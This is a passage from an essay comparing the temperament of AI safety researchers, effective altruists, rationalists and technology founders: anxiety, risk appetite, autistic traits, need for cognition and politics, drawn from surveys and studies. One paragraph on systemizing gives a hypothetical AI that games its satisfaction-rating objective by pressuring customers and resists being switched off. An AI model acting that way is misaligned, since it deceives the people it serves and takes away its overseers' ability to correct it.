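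Those numbers are similar to the ones in other demanding careers. When the journal *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% said they had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. Like postdocs, many people in AI safety move between short fellowships and grants and compete for a small number of permanent jobs. Some of their anxiety may therefore come from job insecurity rather than fear of an AI catastrophe.

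The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, remembered feeling a "high" on first taking existential risk seriously, because the ideas were as interesting as good science fiction and offered a chance to do something important. Therapists who treat people in the field told Rodriguez that this is common, and that some clients later slip into a constant, low-level state of emergency. If this pattern is typical, people join out of curiosity and a sense of purpose, and anxiety comes afterwards.

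Greenberg himself is closer to the stereotype. He says he has been a worrier all his life and tends to look for things that could go wrong. But he also expects topics this large and frightening to cause high rates of worry in people who weren't born worriers.

### Anxiety as a filter

Before the 2018 results came out, people had often predicted that EAs would be unusually neurotic. One reader of the results suggested that those people had confused the anxiety EA causes with the anxiety people bring to it. The reader compared EAs to air traffic controllers, whose work is stressful but who may be calmer than average, because anxious people choose other careers or fail the psychological screening. EA could put anxious people off in the same way, because its members encourage each other to take risks, rely on temporary grants for much of their work, and keep asking whether their projects are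 doing any good.

A researcher at Rethink Priorities replied that the test was meant to measure a lasting trait, and that EA was unlikely to have much effect on whether people call themselves "anxious, easily upset". But the researcher agreed that one couldn't tell from the survey whether male EAs were calmer because calm men were more likely to join or because anxious men were more likely to leave. Finding out would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

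Dropout could explain the whole gap only if anxious men left much more often than calm men. Suppose new male members were as anxious as other men, and the gap of 0.39 appeared entirely because anxious members left. If 80% of the men one standard deviation calmer than average stayed, only about 37% of those one standard deviation more anxious than average would have stayed. This is possible over many years, especially when so many people say that strain has made them think about leaving. A combination of the two explanations would require a smaller difference between calm and anxious men at each stage.

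Even if EAs in general are calm, the anxious ones among them may gravitate towards AI safety because it is the most frightening cause. We can work out how strong that tendency would need to be with the formula from the previous section, assuming for simplicity that all male alignment researchers come from EA. Suppose male EAs are 0.39 standard deviations calmer than other men. For male alignment researchers to be as anxious as ordinary men, an EA one standard deviation more anxious than average would have to be 2.2 times as likely to move into alignment as one who was one standard deviation calmer than average. For them to be 0.39 standard deviations *more* anxious than ordinary men, the more anxious EA would have to be almost 5 times as likely to do so.

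The 2024 survey allows a rough test of this without the Brazilian norms, because its EAs and alignment researchers answered the same personality questions. AE Studio reports that the EAs were significantly more agreeable and conscientious, but it mentions no significant difference in neuroticism. With groups of these sizes, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations would have been statistically significant. The higher share of men among the alignment researchers could have hidden another 0.1 or so. So a moderate tendency for anxious EAs to choose alignment could have gone unnoticed, but a ratio near 5 would have produced a gap of almost 0.8, which would have been hard to miss.

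The evidence therefore suggests that anxiety does not strongly affect who joins either community, at least among men. A weak effect in either direction is still possible, and the evidence provides almost no information about women or about people who came to AI safety by other routes, such as machine learning or government.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Rethink Priorities dropped the personality questions from later EA Surveys because space was short and the answers seemed unlikely to affect anyone's decisions. There appears to be no personality survey of either community from 2025 or 2026. But AE Studio's anonymised data is public, so anyone with suitable norms from English-speaking countries could repeat its comparison, this time with people of the same age and sex.

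## Willingness to take risks in the two camps

Accelerationists call the safety camp timid, and outsiders often call accelerationists reckless. Anxiety scores can't settle either charge, because a calm person may avoid risks and an anxious one may take them. People's answers to direct survey questions about risk are less dramatic than the stereotypes. Effective altruists and alignment researchers describe themselves as only slightly cautious. Technology founders, who stand in for accelerationists here, say they enjoy risk more than their employees do, but their choices are more ordinary when they gamble with real money. Nearly all of this research is about people risking their own money or careers, whereas the two camps disagree about a gamble that would affect everyone.

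### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

AE Studio's 2024 survey, the source of the doubtful result on neuroticism, also measured willingness to take risks. It used the *General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS)* (Zhang, Highhouse and Nye, 2018), in which people rate eight statements, such as "Taking risks makes life more fun" and "I commonly make risky decisions," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

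Scores in both communities roughly followed a bell curve leaning slightly towards caution, and fewer than 15% of people averaged 4 or more. AE Studio calls these attitudes "fairly tepid", especially among alignment researchers, and worries they could discourage bold projects the field needs.

A score of 4 is a demanding threshold, so 15% is not as low as it sounds. To reach it, someone must broadly agree that risk is an important part of their life and that they find it attractive. In a group with an exactly neutral average and a standard deviation of 0.9, only about 13% would score 4 or higher. AE Studio did not report how people outside the two communities score on the same test, so its figures don't show that either community is unusually cautious.

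There is a small reason to suspect that the alignment researchers in the sample are more willing to take risks than the general public. Most were men under 30, and men and young people tend to report more appetite for risk. If the researchers only matched the public, they would be more cautious than is typical for their age and sex.

### Founders

In *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019) compared founders with people who worked alongside them. In 2017 they surveyed the clients of CIC, a company that rents shared offices to start-ups and corporate laboratories, at three sites in the Boston area and one in St. Louis. About 24% of the 5,645 clients responded. The main analysis covered 999 people, including about 185 founders and 560 employees who had never filed a patent.

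Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and financial risks in particular. As a reward for taking part, they chose either a $5 gift card or a ticket in a draw for a $2,000 gift card. The ticket was worth about $2 on average, so anyone who chose it gave up some expected value for a small chance of winning the larger prize.

Depending on the measure, founders were 22% to 41% more tolerant of risk than the employees without patents, and leaders who had not founded a company were 13% to 24% more tolerant than those employees. The gap between founders and these other leaders was smallest for the gift cards, and Kerr and colleagues suggest that some founders may exaggerate their boldness because people expect it of them. The gift cards are an imperfect check, since many professionals would hardly notice losing $5.

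Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*, used larger sums. They recruited 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands, and paid a few randomly chosen participants according to their answers. One task offered a choice between a 50% chance of €300 and a certain payment, which rose in steps from €25 to €250. Participants gave the lowest certain payment they would accept. For someone indifferent to risk, this would be about €150.

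On average, entrepreneurs and managers both switched between €125 and €150, and employees between €100 and €125. By this measure, entrepreneurs were no bolder than managers, and all three groups were mildly cautious. Yet when the same people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, the entrepreneurs rated themselves higher than the managers did.

Entrepreneurs did mind losses less than managers and employees. In another task, participants could accept or refuse a coin toss that would either win them €6 or cost them between €1 and €10. Their average answers imply that a typical entrepreneur would risk about €5.40 to win €6, a manager about €5.10 and an employee about €4.90. Koudstaal and colleagues could not tell whether people who mind losses less become entrepreneurs or whether running a business gets people used to losing money.

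Many of the Dutch entrepreneurs had little in common with founders of AI companies, and 43% had at most one employee. But the main results were the same when the researchers looked only at entrepreneurs with larger businesses or higher incomes.

These results help explain why earlier research was inconsistent. Koudstaal and colleagues point out that questionnaire studies had mostly found entrepreneurs to be more tolerant of risk, while experiments with real money had found no difference. A 2001 meta-analysis concluded that entrepreneurs were less risk-averse than managers, but a 2004 reply described the question as unresolved.

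None of these comparisons shows what founders were like before they started a company. The best evidence on that comes from Hvide and Panos's *Risk Tolerance and Entrepreneurship*, which used investment records for 400,000 people. Those who owned shares were about 50% more likely to start a company later, a selection ratio of 1.5. Their companies had about 25% lower sales than other founders' companies. Share ownership is only a rough sign of risk tolerance, because wealthier people are more likely to own shares and can more easily afford to start a company. If the result does reflect risk tolerance, bold people are somewhat more likely to become founders, but plenty of cautious people do too.

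### Successful founders and the rest

The largest study of founders' personalities, *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), analysed the Twitter posts of 32,732 founders with IBM software that estimates Big Five traits from word choice. It then compared 4,400 founders whose companies had raised more than $100,000 with 6,685 employees. The biggest difference was in adventurousness, which in this model means a liking for variety and for starting new things. Founders also seemed less modest and more energetic. Using only the estimated traits, a computer program could tell founders from employees 82.5% of the time.

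That accuracy probably overstates how unusual founders are. People who use Twitter to promote a new product will write about new things whatever their temperament. The employees also came from the occupations least likely to produce founders. A comparison with software engineers would be more relevant to AI and would probably show a smaller gap.

Samples of founders can also be skewed towards those who succeeded. McCarthy and colleagues found their founders through Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and acknowledge that companies that fail early are less likely to appear there. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (Danilovska, Klados and colleagues, 2026) deliberately left out unsuccessful founders. It compared 6,142 founders who had met targets for funding, revenue or the sale of their company with 2,004 corporate managers and 1,861 people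 who hoped to start a company. The successful founders scored far higher on all six traits measured. The smallest gaps were in "courageous decision-making" (d = 0.83 compared with managers and 0.97 compared with aspiring entrepreneurs), and the largest were in resilience (1.62 and 1.77).

These gaps are very large for personality research, partly because of how Danilovska and colleagues wrote the questionnaire. They based it on the autobiographies of famous founders, including Elon Musk and Steve Jobs, and on interviews with investors and mentors. A high score therefore means someone describes themselves much as famous founders do.

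The aspiring entrepreneurs scored slightly lower on courage than the managers (3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.1), though they should have scored higher if courage made people want to start companies. The successful founders averaged 3.7. Perhaps only the boldest aspirants succeed, or perhaps success makes people feel brave. Age may also matter, since more than half of the aspirants were under 30 and most of the founders were over 40.

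Less anxious founders also seem more likely to succeed. At CIC, founders were somewhat more neurotic than the employees around them, contrary to the stereotypes. But *Founder personality and entrepreneurial outcomes* found that neurotic founders did worse at every stage, from raising a first round of investment to selling the company or listing its shares. The study estimated founders' traits from their digital footprints, using 10,541 founder–company pairs.

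Suppose half of 1,000 new founders are anxious, and investors fund 10% of the anxious ones and 20% of the calm ones. Only a third of the funded founders will be anxious. The best-known accelerationists are mostly investors and funded founders, so they may be calmer than the many people who tried to start a technology company and failed.

### Overconfidence and optimism

A person can take a big risk because they enjoy risk or because they don't realise how big it is. Astebro, Herz and colleagues (2014), in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, warn that overconfidence can look like a low aversion to risk. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of success. One founder knows this and likes the gamble, while another is cautious but thinks the chance is 50%. Both quit their jobs, and an observer who knew only that would think them equally bold.

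Overconfidence takes several forms. People may overestimate how well they will do, wrongly think they are better than others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate. In *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, a meta-analysis of 62 studies, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) found that these forms have different effects at different stages of building a company. Chwolka and Raith, however, call the overconfident entrepreneur a myth and emphasise the information that people have when they decide.

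Optimism is easier to document than willingness to take risks. Segal and Rachitsky (2026) found in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* that founders and executives were more optimistic about their careers than other technology workers (d = 0.56) and more excited about AI. They attribute this to founders having more control over their futures, but warn that founders whose companies had failed were missing from the sample.

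The people who run alignment organisations show a similar pattern. AE Studio asked alignment researchers how far they agreed with statements about their general outlook rather than AI, such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". It found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among those who led or helped to lead an organisation. These leaders made up 18% of the sample, or about 22 people, so the cluster must be small.

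Founding an organisation probably selects for optimism whatever the organisation does. Even a non-profit that studies dangerous AI needs someone to raise money, hire staff and spend years on work that may fail, and people who expect failure are unlikely to volunteer. Pessimists who do start one may give up sooner. Leading an organisation could also make people more hopeful by giving them more control. Either way, optimism among technology founders is weak evidence about accelerationists.

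### Personal risk and risk to everyone

All eight statements in the test that AE Studio used are about the respondent's own life, and none mentions harm to other people. The one that comes closest to serious danger is "I would take a risk even if it meant I might get hurt."

Taking a risk oneself is different from imposing it on others. Someone who bets their savings on a start-up has agreed to the risk and would collect any winnings. A company that builds a dangerous AI system would expose billions of people who never agreed to the risk and may gain little from the system. A person who accepts the dangers of rock climbing could consider that indefensible, while someone who would never bet €10 on a coin toss might endanger others by texting while driving.

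A taste for personal risk could still influence views on AI. Developers would share in any catastrophe, so they are partly taking the risk for themselves, and those who find a small chance of death acceptable may assume that others do too. People who mind losses less might also find the accelerationist case more convincing, because accelerationists stress the cures and wealth that people would miss out on if AI were delayed, while the safety camp stresses the danger to what people already have.

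But people's attitudes to one kind of risk don't reliably predict their attitudes to another, even when only money is involved. In the Dutch experiment, people's choices about risky gains, possible losses and unknown odds were only weakly correlated. A test of personal risk-taking is probably no better at predicting what someone thinks humanity should risk. Surveys that measure willingness to take risks and support for AI in the same people can test this directly.

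Beliefs about the odds of catastrophe can also outweigh differences in temperament. Suppose a cautious person would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and a bolder person would accept 10%. If the cautious person thinks the chance is 0.1% and the bolder one thinks it is 30%, the cautious person will want to go ahead and the bolder one will want to stop. This may be why people with an ordinary appetite for risk can strongly oppose AI development. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing AI or dramatically slowing it down, though their risk scores were only slightly on the cautious side.

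Many alignment researchers gave up secure, well-paid work for much less secure jobs, which also counts against the stereotype that they are timid. How bold this was depends on what they gave up. Fuentelsaz, Maicas and Montero argue in *Do You Need to be Risk-Tolerant to Become an Entrepreneur?* that the link between risk tolerance and starting a company depends on a person's skills and the alternatives they would sacrifice. Likewise, a recent graduate who accepts a six-month grant risks much less than an engineer who leaves a senior post, and about 60% of AE Studio's alignment sample had been in the field for less than two years. Someone who expects AI to upend most careers within a decade may not see a conventional job as the safe choice.

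Some heads of AI companies also contradict the stereotype, because they have warned about AI's dangers and still build it. Dario Amodei signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Anthropic has continued to build more powerful models. Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. These founders may enjoy risk, or want the money and influence. They may also believe that someone will build the technology anyway and that they would do it more safely than their rivals. Some of them may be right, but they can't all be, and people are often overconfident that they are more careful than their competitors.

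Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, doesn't fit the stereotype of either camp. His fund was a major source of money for AI safety, but his company exposed its customers to risk, and Danilovska and colleagues list him among the founders whose failures can harm customers, investors and society.

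## Systemizing and the taste for abstract thought

Rationalists have suspected since LessWrong's early days that their community attracts systemizers, people with a taste for rule-based systems. The available surveys partly support this. LessWrong readers report more autistic traits than the average person, and effective altruists report that they enjoy abstract thought more than most people do. But people in technical jobs also report more autistic traits, and both camps recruit heavily from technical jobs, so these traits may not explain which side someone takes.

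### What the questionnaires measure

Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues designed the Systemizing Quotient, a questionnaire, to measure systemizing. The revised version has 75 statements, and people earn one or two points for each answer that suggests a liking for systems, depending on how strongly they agree or disagree. One statement is about wanting to know a computer's exact hard drive capacity and processor speed before buying it. Programmers might agree with that because of their work, so the test partly measures an interest in technology.

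The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) has 50 statements about social life, habits and interests. Each answer typical of autistic people earns one point, however strong the agreement, so scores run from 0 to 50. Someone who finds conversation difficult could score high without caring how machines work. The AQ therefore measures systemizing only indirectly, but rationalists have used it far more often than the Systemizing Quotient.

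When Baron-Cohen's team introduced the test, about 80% of autistic people and 2% of the comparison group scored 32 or more, which counts as high. Most high scorers may still not be autistic, because autistic people are a small minority of the population. If 100 out of 10,000 adults are autistic, about 80 of them and 198 of the other 9,900 would score that high, so more than two-thirds of the high scorers would not be autistic. The test isn't decisive in clinics either. Among people whose doctors had referred them for an autism assessment, 26% of those who turned out not to be autistic scored above the same threshold.

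### The LessWrong polls

In 2010 a LessWrong user posted about Asperger's syndrome, which doctors now diagnose as autism, and invited readers to take the AQ. Of the 82 people who responded, 26% scored 32 or more. The user worried that high scorers had been keener to respond, so they wrote a second post asking for answers from people who had considered taking the test but hadn't. Another 186 people replied. According to *Aspergers Survey Re-results*, 28% of all 268 respondents had high scores, which means the share in the second round was about 29%. The proportion who said they had already been diagnosed with Asperger's rose from 5% to 7.5%. The user concluded that response bias was probably not distorting the results much.

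One reader disagreed, pointing out that respondents had passed through several filters. They first had to learn about the test, which the original post mentioned only in its last paragraph. Some of those who did took it immediately, and some of the rest took it later, when the user asked again. People with high scores might have been more likely to pass every filter. But everyone in both rounds had learned about the test, so comparing the rounds could not show whether high scorers were more likely to learn about it.

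Suppose LessWrong had 10,000 readers, of whom 10% would score 32 or more on the test. Suppose too that high scorers are more interested in autism, so 30% of them read as far as the link, compared with 10% of other readers. Whatever their score, 10% of those who reach the link take the test at once, and 20% of the rest take it later.

| | High scorers | Other readers | Share with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
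| All readers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Read as far as the link | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Took the test at once | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Took the test later | 54 | 162 | 25% |

The two rounds agree perfectly, and both are wrong by a factor of 2.5.

The user thought it contrived to suppose that an interest in autism would affect who read the post but not who filled in a long questionnaire. The reader replied that it might well have affected both, and that the similar results only suggested the bias was about as strong among people who answered at once as among those who answered later. The second request had also appeared in a post about Asperger's, which people uninterested in the subject were likely to skip.

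A threefold bias of this kind is realistic. When the blog Cognitive Daily added a question about sexual orientation to an unrelated survey, about 5% of respondents said they were homosexual. When it advertised a poll as being about sexual orientation, about 15% did.

The reader advised avoiding such selection because it is so hard to correct afterwards. LessWrong's general survey in 2012 came closer to avoiding it, because people who opened the survey had no reason to expect questions about autism. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) gives an average AQ of 24.1, compared with 16.4 for the test's original comparison group. A quarter of respondents scored 30 or more, so the share at 32 or above was probably a little lower than in the 2010 polls.

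Selection bias was still possible, because only 367 of the 1,195 respondents gave an AQ score, and people who thought they might be autistic had more reason to take the test. The reported standard deviation of 12.2 was also suspiciously high. The middle half of the scores fell between 17 and 30, which would imply a standard deviation of about 10 if the scores followed a bell curve. A few joke answers or typing errors could explain the difference, but they can't have affected the average much, since the median was 24.

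### A fairer comparison

About 62% of the people who took the 2012 survey worked or studied in computing, engineering, mathematics or physics, and 89% were men. Comparing them with the general public mixes up the effects of joining LessWrong, working with computers and being male.

The largest study of the AQ partly separates these. Ruzich, Allison and colleagues (2015), in *Sex and STEM Occupation Predict Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) Scores*, analysed 450,394 tests taken on a British television channel's website, mostly after a medical programme ran an item about autism. People in science and technology jobs averaged 21.9, compared with 18.9 for people in other jobs. The paper reports this as an effect size of 0.26, although its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.35. Men averaged 21.6 and women 19.0.

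| Group | Average AQ |
|---|---|
| Original comparison group | 16.4 |
| Non-clinical samples in an earlier review | 16.9 |
| Television website: other jobs | 18.9 |
| Television website: science and technology jobs | 21.9 |
| LessWrong survey, 2012 | 24.1 |
| Autistic people in the earlier review | 35.2 |

LessWrong readers scored almost 8 points above the original comparison group on the AQ but only about 2 points above the technical workers, so the selection ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. With the standard deviations from the television study and the formula from the section on filters, the 8-point gap implies that someone one standard deviation above average on the AQ was almost 6 times as likely to join LessWrong as someone one standard deviation below. The 2-point gap implies a ratio of only 1.6 among technical workers.

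The true ratio may be higher than 1.6. Many of the television viewers probably took the test because they suspected they were autistic, and the whole sample averaged about 3 points more than the people in the earlier review. If technical workers in general average 19 rather than 22, the gap grows to 5 points and the ratio to about 3. But the LessWrong readers who chose to take the AQ may also have had more autistic traits than those who didn't. The data are consistent with anything from a slight preference to a fairly strong one.

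High scores are also less unusual among technical men than the original 2% suggests. The model Ruzich and colleagues fitted to their data implies that about 17% of 30-year-old men in technical jobs would exceed the threshold, compared with about 8% of women the same age in other jobs. The 28% in the LessWrong polls is much less striking when compared with that 17%.

LessWrong has since become even more technical. In its 2023 survey, about 71% of respondents who gave a field were in computing, engineering, mathematics or physics, and the share working on AI had risen from 3% to 16%. The average AQ score of current members would therefore need to be compared with that of an even more technical group.

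Only 13.5% of the 2012 respondents picked unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, while 23% picked an engineered pandemic.

### Effective altruists and need for cognition

The 2018 EA Survey measured need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful and abstract thinking, with four statements, including "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me." The 1,511 people who answered averaged 4.35 out of 5.

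Rethink Priorities found that the effective altruists scored higher than British and American samples who had answered the same four questions as part of a longer test. Men tend to score slightly higher than women, and the EA sample was mostly male, but Rethink Priorities doubted that this could explain such a large difference. In a separate survey of 536 people, donors who had pledged at least 10% of their lifetime income to effective charities also had a higher need for cognition than other people from the same countries.

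The gap is much smaller when the comparison group consists of people who take psychological tests for fun. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) studied visitors to YourMorals.org, where volunteers complete questionnaires and compare their scores with other people's. Liberals there averaged 4.15 on need for cognition, libertarians 4.24 and conservatives 3.93. The effective altruists were only about 0.3 standard deviations above the liberals and 0.2 above the libertarians, assuming the longer test that the visitors took gives comparable scores. These effective altruists had filled in an optional section of a long survey, and anyone who does that probably has some taste for thinking.

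Need for cognition could affect who encounters a camp's ideas more than who accepts them. The writings that introduced AI risk to the public were mostly books and long forum posts, which people who dislike abstract argument were unlikely to finish. In the survey of New York University students, test scores were related more to who had encountered the ideas than to who accepted them, but the survey did not measure need for cognition.

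The trait also differs from anxiety in what it implies about a group's judgement. People who enjoy thinking tend to form opinions by examining arguments, while others rely more on cues such as how attractive or credible a speaker seems. If effective altruists joined because they like examining arguments, their agreement would be somewhat more informative than if they had joined out of fear. But people who enjoy intricate reasoning may also give an argument too much credit because it is intricate.

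### Libertarians and systemizing

Nobody appears to have given the Systemizing Quotient to accelerationists. The closest substitute is research on libertarians, since e/acc has a libertarian slant, but the match is loose because accelerationists come from across the political spectrum and most libertarians have no particular view on AI.

Iyer and colleagues found that libertarians scored higher on systemizing than liberals or conservatives. The gap with liberals was 0.49 standard deviations. But 80% of the libertarians were men, compared with 51% of the liberals, and men score higher on systemizing. The gap was 0.41 among women but only 0.22 among men, so about 59% of libertarian men would score above the average liberal man.

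Libertarians differed more in empathizing, the drive to identify other people's thoughts and feelings and to respond with an appropriate emotion. Libertarian men scored 0.60 standard deviations below liberal men on this trait. Libertarians were the only group that scored higher on systemizing than on empathizing.

Later research from the same website suggests that empathizing matters more for people's politics. In *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) sorted 7,595 people into five types, from those who mostly empathize to those who mostly systemize, by the difference between their systemizing and empathizing scores on a common scale. In the most extreme systemizing type, 17% of men and 10% of women called themselves libertarians, compared with about 7% of the whole sample. Most people of this type, 64% of the men and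 68% of the women, called themselves liberals. These percentages are rough because the type made up only 2.5% of the sample, or about 190 people.

Greenberg and colleagues also asked 805 people how much they valued economic liberty, for example by having them rate the statement that successful business people have a right to enjoy their wealth as they see fit. The difference between systemizing and empathizing had a weak correlation with economic liberty (0.18 among men and 0.22 among women). This correlation came from empathizing, since people who valued economic liberty more tended to have less of a drive to empathize (−0.22 and −0.28). They were about as interested in systems as anyone else (0.04 and 0.08), although the paper's summary describes the result as a link between systemizing and liberty.

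If accelerationists resemble libertarians in this respect, they may differ from the safety camp more in empathy than in systemizing. The 2018 EA Survey provides slight evidence for this. Effective altruists averaged 3.54 out of 5 on two statements about concern for others, such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." On a longer version of the same scale, the YourMorals.org libertarians averaged 3.21, the conservatives 3.57 and the liberals 3.92. Effective altruists were closer to the conservatives than to the liberals, even though most effective altruists are on the political left. The high share of men in EA probably explains part of this, and two statements are weak evidence for any comparison between groups.

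The rationalists are a further reason to doubt that systemizing or libertarian politics pushes people towards acceleration. Their forum, LessWrong, became the intellectual home of the AI safety camp, although it was full of technical people and included many libertarians and some founders. In the 2012 survey, 30% of LessWrong users called themselves libertarians, about four times the share among American visitors to YourMorals.org. The two lists of options differed, which may have exaggerated the contrast, but the share on LessWrong was still 25% in 2023. Almost 10% of the 2012 respondents had already started a business.

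### How systemizers could end up on either side

Systemizing might make people worry about AI, because the usual argument treats an AI as a system that follows its objective whatever the consequences. If a company trains an AI to maximise customers' satisfaction ratings, for example, the AI might learn to pressure customers into giving high ratings, which satisfies the rule its designers wrote but defeats their purpose. A more capable AI might also prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't raise the ratings once it is off. Someone who enjoys working out what follows from a set of rules may check each step of this argument and accept the conclusion, however strange it sounds, while someone with less patience for this may find the conclusion absurd and never look at the steps.

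The other half of the AQ could matter too, because people who are less sensitive to social disapproval may find it easier to hold an opinion that others laugh at. But the recruits in Ahmed's research wanted a place to discuss AI risk without stigma, so they evidently noticed the disapproval.

Systemizing could just as plausibly lead people to accelerationism. The founders of e/acc derived a view of evolution, markets and technology from thermodynamics, which is a highly systematic way to make a political argument. Economics also appeals to systemizers because it explains how prices coordinate millions of people without anyone in charge. An engineer with this outlook may think of AI failures as faults that developers will find and fix by building and testing, as they do with other machines. The same engineer may distrust arguments about hypothetical future agents because those arguments include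 little detail about how real AI systems work.

Both camps argue that some systems are too complex for people to control. The safety camp applies this idea to advanced AI and concludes that developers should slow down, while accelerationists apply it to the economy and conclude that regulators should leave it alone. A person who likes thinking about complex systems could find either argument compelling, and the Systemizing Quotient doesn't indicate which one.

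Suppose technical workers average 0.35 standard deviations above the public on systemizing, and both camps recruit only from technical workers, without regard to how much they systemize. Both camps will then also average 0.35 above the public. By the usual formula, a person one standard deviation above average would be about twice as likely to join each camp as a person one below. Researchers who surveyed only one camp might think they had found the temperament behind its views, but a person's score would not help predict which camp they belonged to.

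Systemizing could still divide the camps, because technical people differ from one another. In the television study, AQ scores varied slightly more among technical workers than among everyone else, so the trait could influence which of them join. The AI researchers who accepted the arguments in Gates's interviews may have been stronger or weaker systemizers than those who rejected them. Finding out would require giving the Systemizing Quotient to members of both camps and to technical workers who had heard the arguments and joined neither.

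## How founders and accelerationists view markets, liberty and regulation

Technology founders combine political views that are rarely found together elsewhere. In 2017 most were Democrats who wanted higher taxes on the rich, but they opposed regulation about as strongly as Republican donors did. Computer science students who had probably never run a company shared part of this outlook, so the outlook may influence who enters the technology industry.

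It is harder to say whether this also separates the two AI camps. Alignment researchers lean left too, and they seem to value freedom from government control at least as much as other effective altruists do. Several famous founders and investors have switched to the Republicans since 2017, but they may not have changed their minds about regulation.

### The 2017 survey of founders

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, start from the idea that lasting values guide people's careers as well as their votes. Someone who admires entrepreneurs may be both keener than most to start a company and warier of regulation. People in an industry would then agree about politics partly because of who chose to enter it. The researchers accept that success and shared experience at work could also make people's views more alike.

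The researchers took their sample from the start-up directory Crunchbase. In February 2017 they emailed 4,245 founders and chief executives, and 691 (16%) replied. They analysed the answers of the 603 who were American citizens or residents, most of whom were millionaires. People whose companies had closed were less likely to reply, perhaps because their email addresses no longer worked. The researchers put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

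About 75% of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Some 83% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

To check that the same people held both sets of views, the researchers asked everyone which of four positions came closest to their own:

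| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% | 54% | 29% |
| Don't regulate tightly, do tax the wealthy | 60% | 35% | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 4% | 27% |

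Founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority chose to tax the wealthy without tight regulation. Wealth alone doesn't explain this, since only 30% of the millionaires in the public sample made the same choice. Founders still differed from the other groups when the researchers controlled for education, sex, age and income, and when they compared people in the same postal areas.

Fewer than a quarter of founders (23.5%) said they would like a society where government provides only defence and policing, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans among the public. Commentators nevertheless often call founders libertarians. Interviewed in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra summarised the founders' approach as letting markets work and redistributing the income afterwards.

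Ferenstein, the journalist on the team, thinks optimism connects these views. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein reports that 80% of founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that increased equality but slowed growth. In Ferenstein's view, founders support public spending on schools and research because it speeds up innovation, and they oppose unions and strict rules because they expect them to slow it down. An accelerationist would recognise this reasoning, but it is Ferenstein's interpretation, based partly on conversations with dozens of founders. The survey did not test whether optimism causes the other views.

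### Principle or self-interest?

Founders make more money when regulation is light, so their opposition to it could simply be self-interest. To test this, the researchers asked about regulation of industries in which most technology founders have no stake.

A random half of each group judged whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half judged whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% called Uber's price rises fair and 96% said the same of the florists'. Most of the public disapproved of the florists' price rises, including 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

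So founders weren't just defending a technology company. But some favouritism is still possible, because 96% approved of the florists, which left almost no room for Uber's approval to be higher. Founders may also sympathise with florists as fellow business owners.

A second experiment varied the wording of a statement that government regulation does more harm than good. Some people read about regulation of business in general, and others about regulation of a particular industry. They answered on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher scores mean more hostility to regulation:

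| Regulation of... | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business in general | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| The technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| The pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |
| The financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |

Mentioning technology made founders 0.28 points more hostile to regulation and Democratic donors 0.46 points more hostile, though few of those donors would have had a stake in the industry. Broockman and colleagues conclude that founders weren't giving their own industry special treatment.

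In the other rows, the founders look less principled, or at least less uniformly opposed to regulation. They were barely more hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating business in general, and less hostile to regulating banks and drug companies. The gap between their answers on technology and finance was 0.78 points, twice as large as among ordinary Democrats. The gap was just as large among Democratic donors, so it may reflect a common view among politically active Democrats, though self-interest could also explain it among the founders.

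The researchers also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six areas. They scored the answers from 0 (increase) to 1 (decrease), so 0.5 means no change on balance. For finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, founders averaged 0.28, compared with 0.20 for Democratic donors and ordinary Democrats combined. For drones, self-driving cars and internet data, founders averaged 0.35 and the Democrats 0.25. Founders were less supportive of regulation than Democrats by about the same amount in technology as in other industries.

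Yet a score of 0.35 is still on the side of more regulation. Across the three technology areas, founders who wanted stricter rules outnumbered those who wanted looser ones by about 30 percentage points. Many people who reject "tight" regulation of business in general evidently accept it for particular technologies, so the 60% figure does not measure the share of founders who would oppose safety rules for AI.

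Broockman told Gelfand that some of the founders' views surely come from self-interest. The founders' answers to the florist question make it hard to believe that all of their views do.

### Students who had not started companies

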